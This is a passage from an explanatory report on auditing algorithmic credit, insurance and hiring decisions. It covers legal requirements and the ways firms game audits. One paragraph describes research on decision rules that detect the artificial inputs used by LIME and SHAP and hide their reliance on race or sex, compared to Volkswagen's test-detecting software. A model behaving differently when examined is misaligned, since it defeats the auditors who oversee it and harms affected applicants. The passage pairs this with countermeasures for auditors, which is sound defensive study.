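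Steps 1 to 4 need no new outcome data, so an auditor can finish them early, but they produce only suspicions. Only step 7 directly tests whether the institution's explanations are good advice. It is also the hardest step, because many rejected people never reapply and the institution may never learn their outcomes.

### What laws and professional standards require

The main legal and professional texts mostly concern the decision rule and how well it predicts. None of the texts in the table requires evidence that acting on a disclosed reason would improve the outcome.

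| Text | What it requires | Closest it comes to the question of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, reasons for denial | The factors that the lender actually scored | The reasons must be true of the rule |
| US Regulation B, validated scoring | Predictive ability, checked periodically | The checks can reveal that scores have stopped predicting |
| Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 | A relationship between each factor and expected outcomes | Factors should be hard to manipulate |
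| EU Court of Justice, C-203/22 | An account of how the institution used a person's data | It may include what different data would have led to |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | An explanation of the decision |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | None |

**Reasons for refusing credit.** In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the duty to give reasons in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, most recently amended in July 2026. One method it accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people at or just above the pass mark, and to report the largest shortfalls. In an invented example, this could look as follows:

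| Factor | Average near the pass mark | Rejected applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Savings | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Age of automobile | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The lender would name the age of the applicant's car, which is the commentary's example of a reason that lenders must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted, so the applicant may not learn from the letter whether an older or a newer car would help. An applicant who correctly guesses that a newer car would help, and borrows to buy one, might get a better score but be less able to repay.

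Regulation B also sets conditions that a credit scoring system must meet, but only if the lender wants to use age as a predictor. Under the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a parallel version of the regulation, the system must be based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, serve the lender's legitimate business interests, use accepted statistical methods, and be revalidated periodically.

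Of the checks these texts describe, revalidation comes closest to testing a rule on people who have adapted to it. The CFPB suggests that lenders calculate the delinquency rate for each range of scores, or check whether recent applicants still resemble the applicants used to validate the system. Either check could reveal widespread gaming. But the lender then only has to restore the system's predictive ability, and it can do that by retraining the system without finding out which features affect repayment.

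Record-keeping rules limit what an auditor could add. Lenders generally have to keep applications for 25 months, and a lender that decides mechanically may keep only the information it entered into the system. By the time a borrower defaults in the fourth year of a mortgage, the original record may be gone.

Federal credit rules on disparities have also become less strict. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April and in effect since July, provides that the Act does not authorise claims based only on a neutral policy's unequal effects. The Supreme Court has recognised such claims in employment and housing, but has not decided whether they are possible under this Act. Lenders therefore have one fewer reason to defend a factor that produces a disparity. Even before the change, a lender could have defended such a factor partly with evidence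 that it predicted default, whether or not it caused default.

American actuaries who design or review insurance classifications follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), known as Standard of Practice No. 12. Under the standard, actuaries should choose characteristics related to expected outcomes, but they don't have to establish cause and effect. The characteristics should also rest on readily verifiable facts that "cannot be easily manipulated". This requirement excludes some of the features that people could game, and actuaries can apply it without knowing what causes the outcome.

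The Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision of *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, open for comment until May 2024, would require slightly more on the first point. Actuaries would need a rational explanation of why the relationship between a characteristic and the risk isn't arbitrary, though still no proof of causation. The draft seems weaker on manipulation, because a characteristic would count as objective if it rests on verifiable facts *or* if the actuary judges that the potential for manipulation is not significant.

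The difference matters for a life insurer that scores people on their daily steps. The insurer can verify the step count in the fitness tracker's log, but people can inflate the count by strapping the tracker to a dog. The step count is a poor choice under the 2005 wording because it is easy to manipulate, while the log alone might be enough under the draft. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the revision as still in development, so the 2005 text still applies.

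In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment in the case, explains that EU data protection law requires the firm to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

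That last suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation and has the same limit. It can be right about how a change would affect the score whether or not the change would help anyone pay their bills.

The judgment may also help auditors. A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same arrangement could let an auditor examine old versions of a rule without making them public.

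Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The organisation doesn't have to say what the person could change, or whether the change would benefit them.

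It is less clear when people can use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original starting date, 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and its rules for those embedded in products to 2 August 2028. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

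But the proposed delay, as described in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), covered only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right arguably already exists. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems are in the postponed part. A rejected borrower would probably be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

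**New York City.** Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each by the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts job performance. The hiring firm could comply with this part of the law by publishing the ratio of 0.84 from the table above.

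### When the audited organisation adapts

An audit is also a decision rule, and organisations have reasons to respond to it. Suppose an employer interviews 100 of 500 applicants from group A and 70 of 500 from group B, so the ratio of group B's interview rate to group A's is 0.7. The employer then interviews 15 more people from group B whom it does not intend to hire. The ratio rises to 0.85, but the same people get the jobs.

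An organisation can sometimes get a better audit result by choosing how to present its tool. For tools that produce scores, the New York rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If groups A and B are equally large, the hiring rule's ratio by this measure is 0.85 before anyone adapts. The ratio is 0.74 at the firm's threshold and would be 0.65 at a threshold of 2. An employer that reports scores and leaves the final selection to a manager may therefore look better than one whose tool makes the same selection automatically.

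A firm can also tailor its explanation to an audit. Suppose the hiring firm learns that its auditor dislikes non-causal features. It keeps its rule but publishes a simpler explanation, that it interviews everyone whose training is above a certain level. If the firm sets that level to pass the same share of applicants, the explanation matches 86 percent of its decisions before anyone adapts. An auditor who accepts explanations that match most decisions would conclude that the firm rewards only training.

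The other 14 percent of decisions contradict the account. An auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen decisions has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This check works only if the firm has claimed that the account describes every decision, because a firm that claimed only to describe the general pattern could dismiss each contradiction as an exception.

A more elaborate trick is to use one rule for real applicants and another for the auditor. Volkswagen did this with diesel engines, whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes decision rules that do something similar. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the rule on many artificial variations of a record, which often look different from real people's records. The rules in the paper used race or sex to decide on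 realistic records and an irrelevant feature to decide on artificial ones. The explanations then pointed mainly to the irrelevant feature.

Auditors can guard against this by starting from decisions that real people received, ideally from letters the applicants supply. If the firm's official rule gives a different result for 1 percent of these decisions, an auditor needs to check about 300 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding a mismatch. An auditor who sees only a copy of the rule on the firm's computer could run a million tests without finding one.

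Some organisations avoid the audit altogether. Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer might not be using such a tool or might have decided that its tool isn't covered.

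Results also depend on how thoroughly the auditor checks. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported on the city's enforcement of the law. The city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Most of these concerned whether companies had published the right documents, which is far easier to check than whether a hiring tool rewards real skill.

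Auditors have to counter a much stronger incentive to manipulate features when the organisation earns money from each change. According to figures cited by Chang and colleagues, upcoding by Medicare insurers costs American taxpayers more than $12 billion a year, while the government spent $100.7 million on audits in 2023, less than 1 percent of that. They add that penalties are rare, which makes it hard to estimate how much an insurer expects to lose by cheating.
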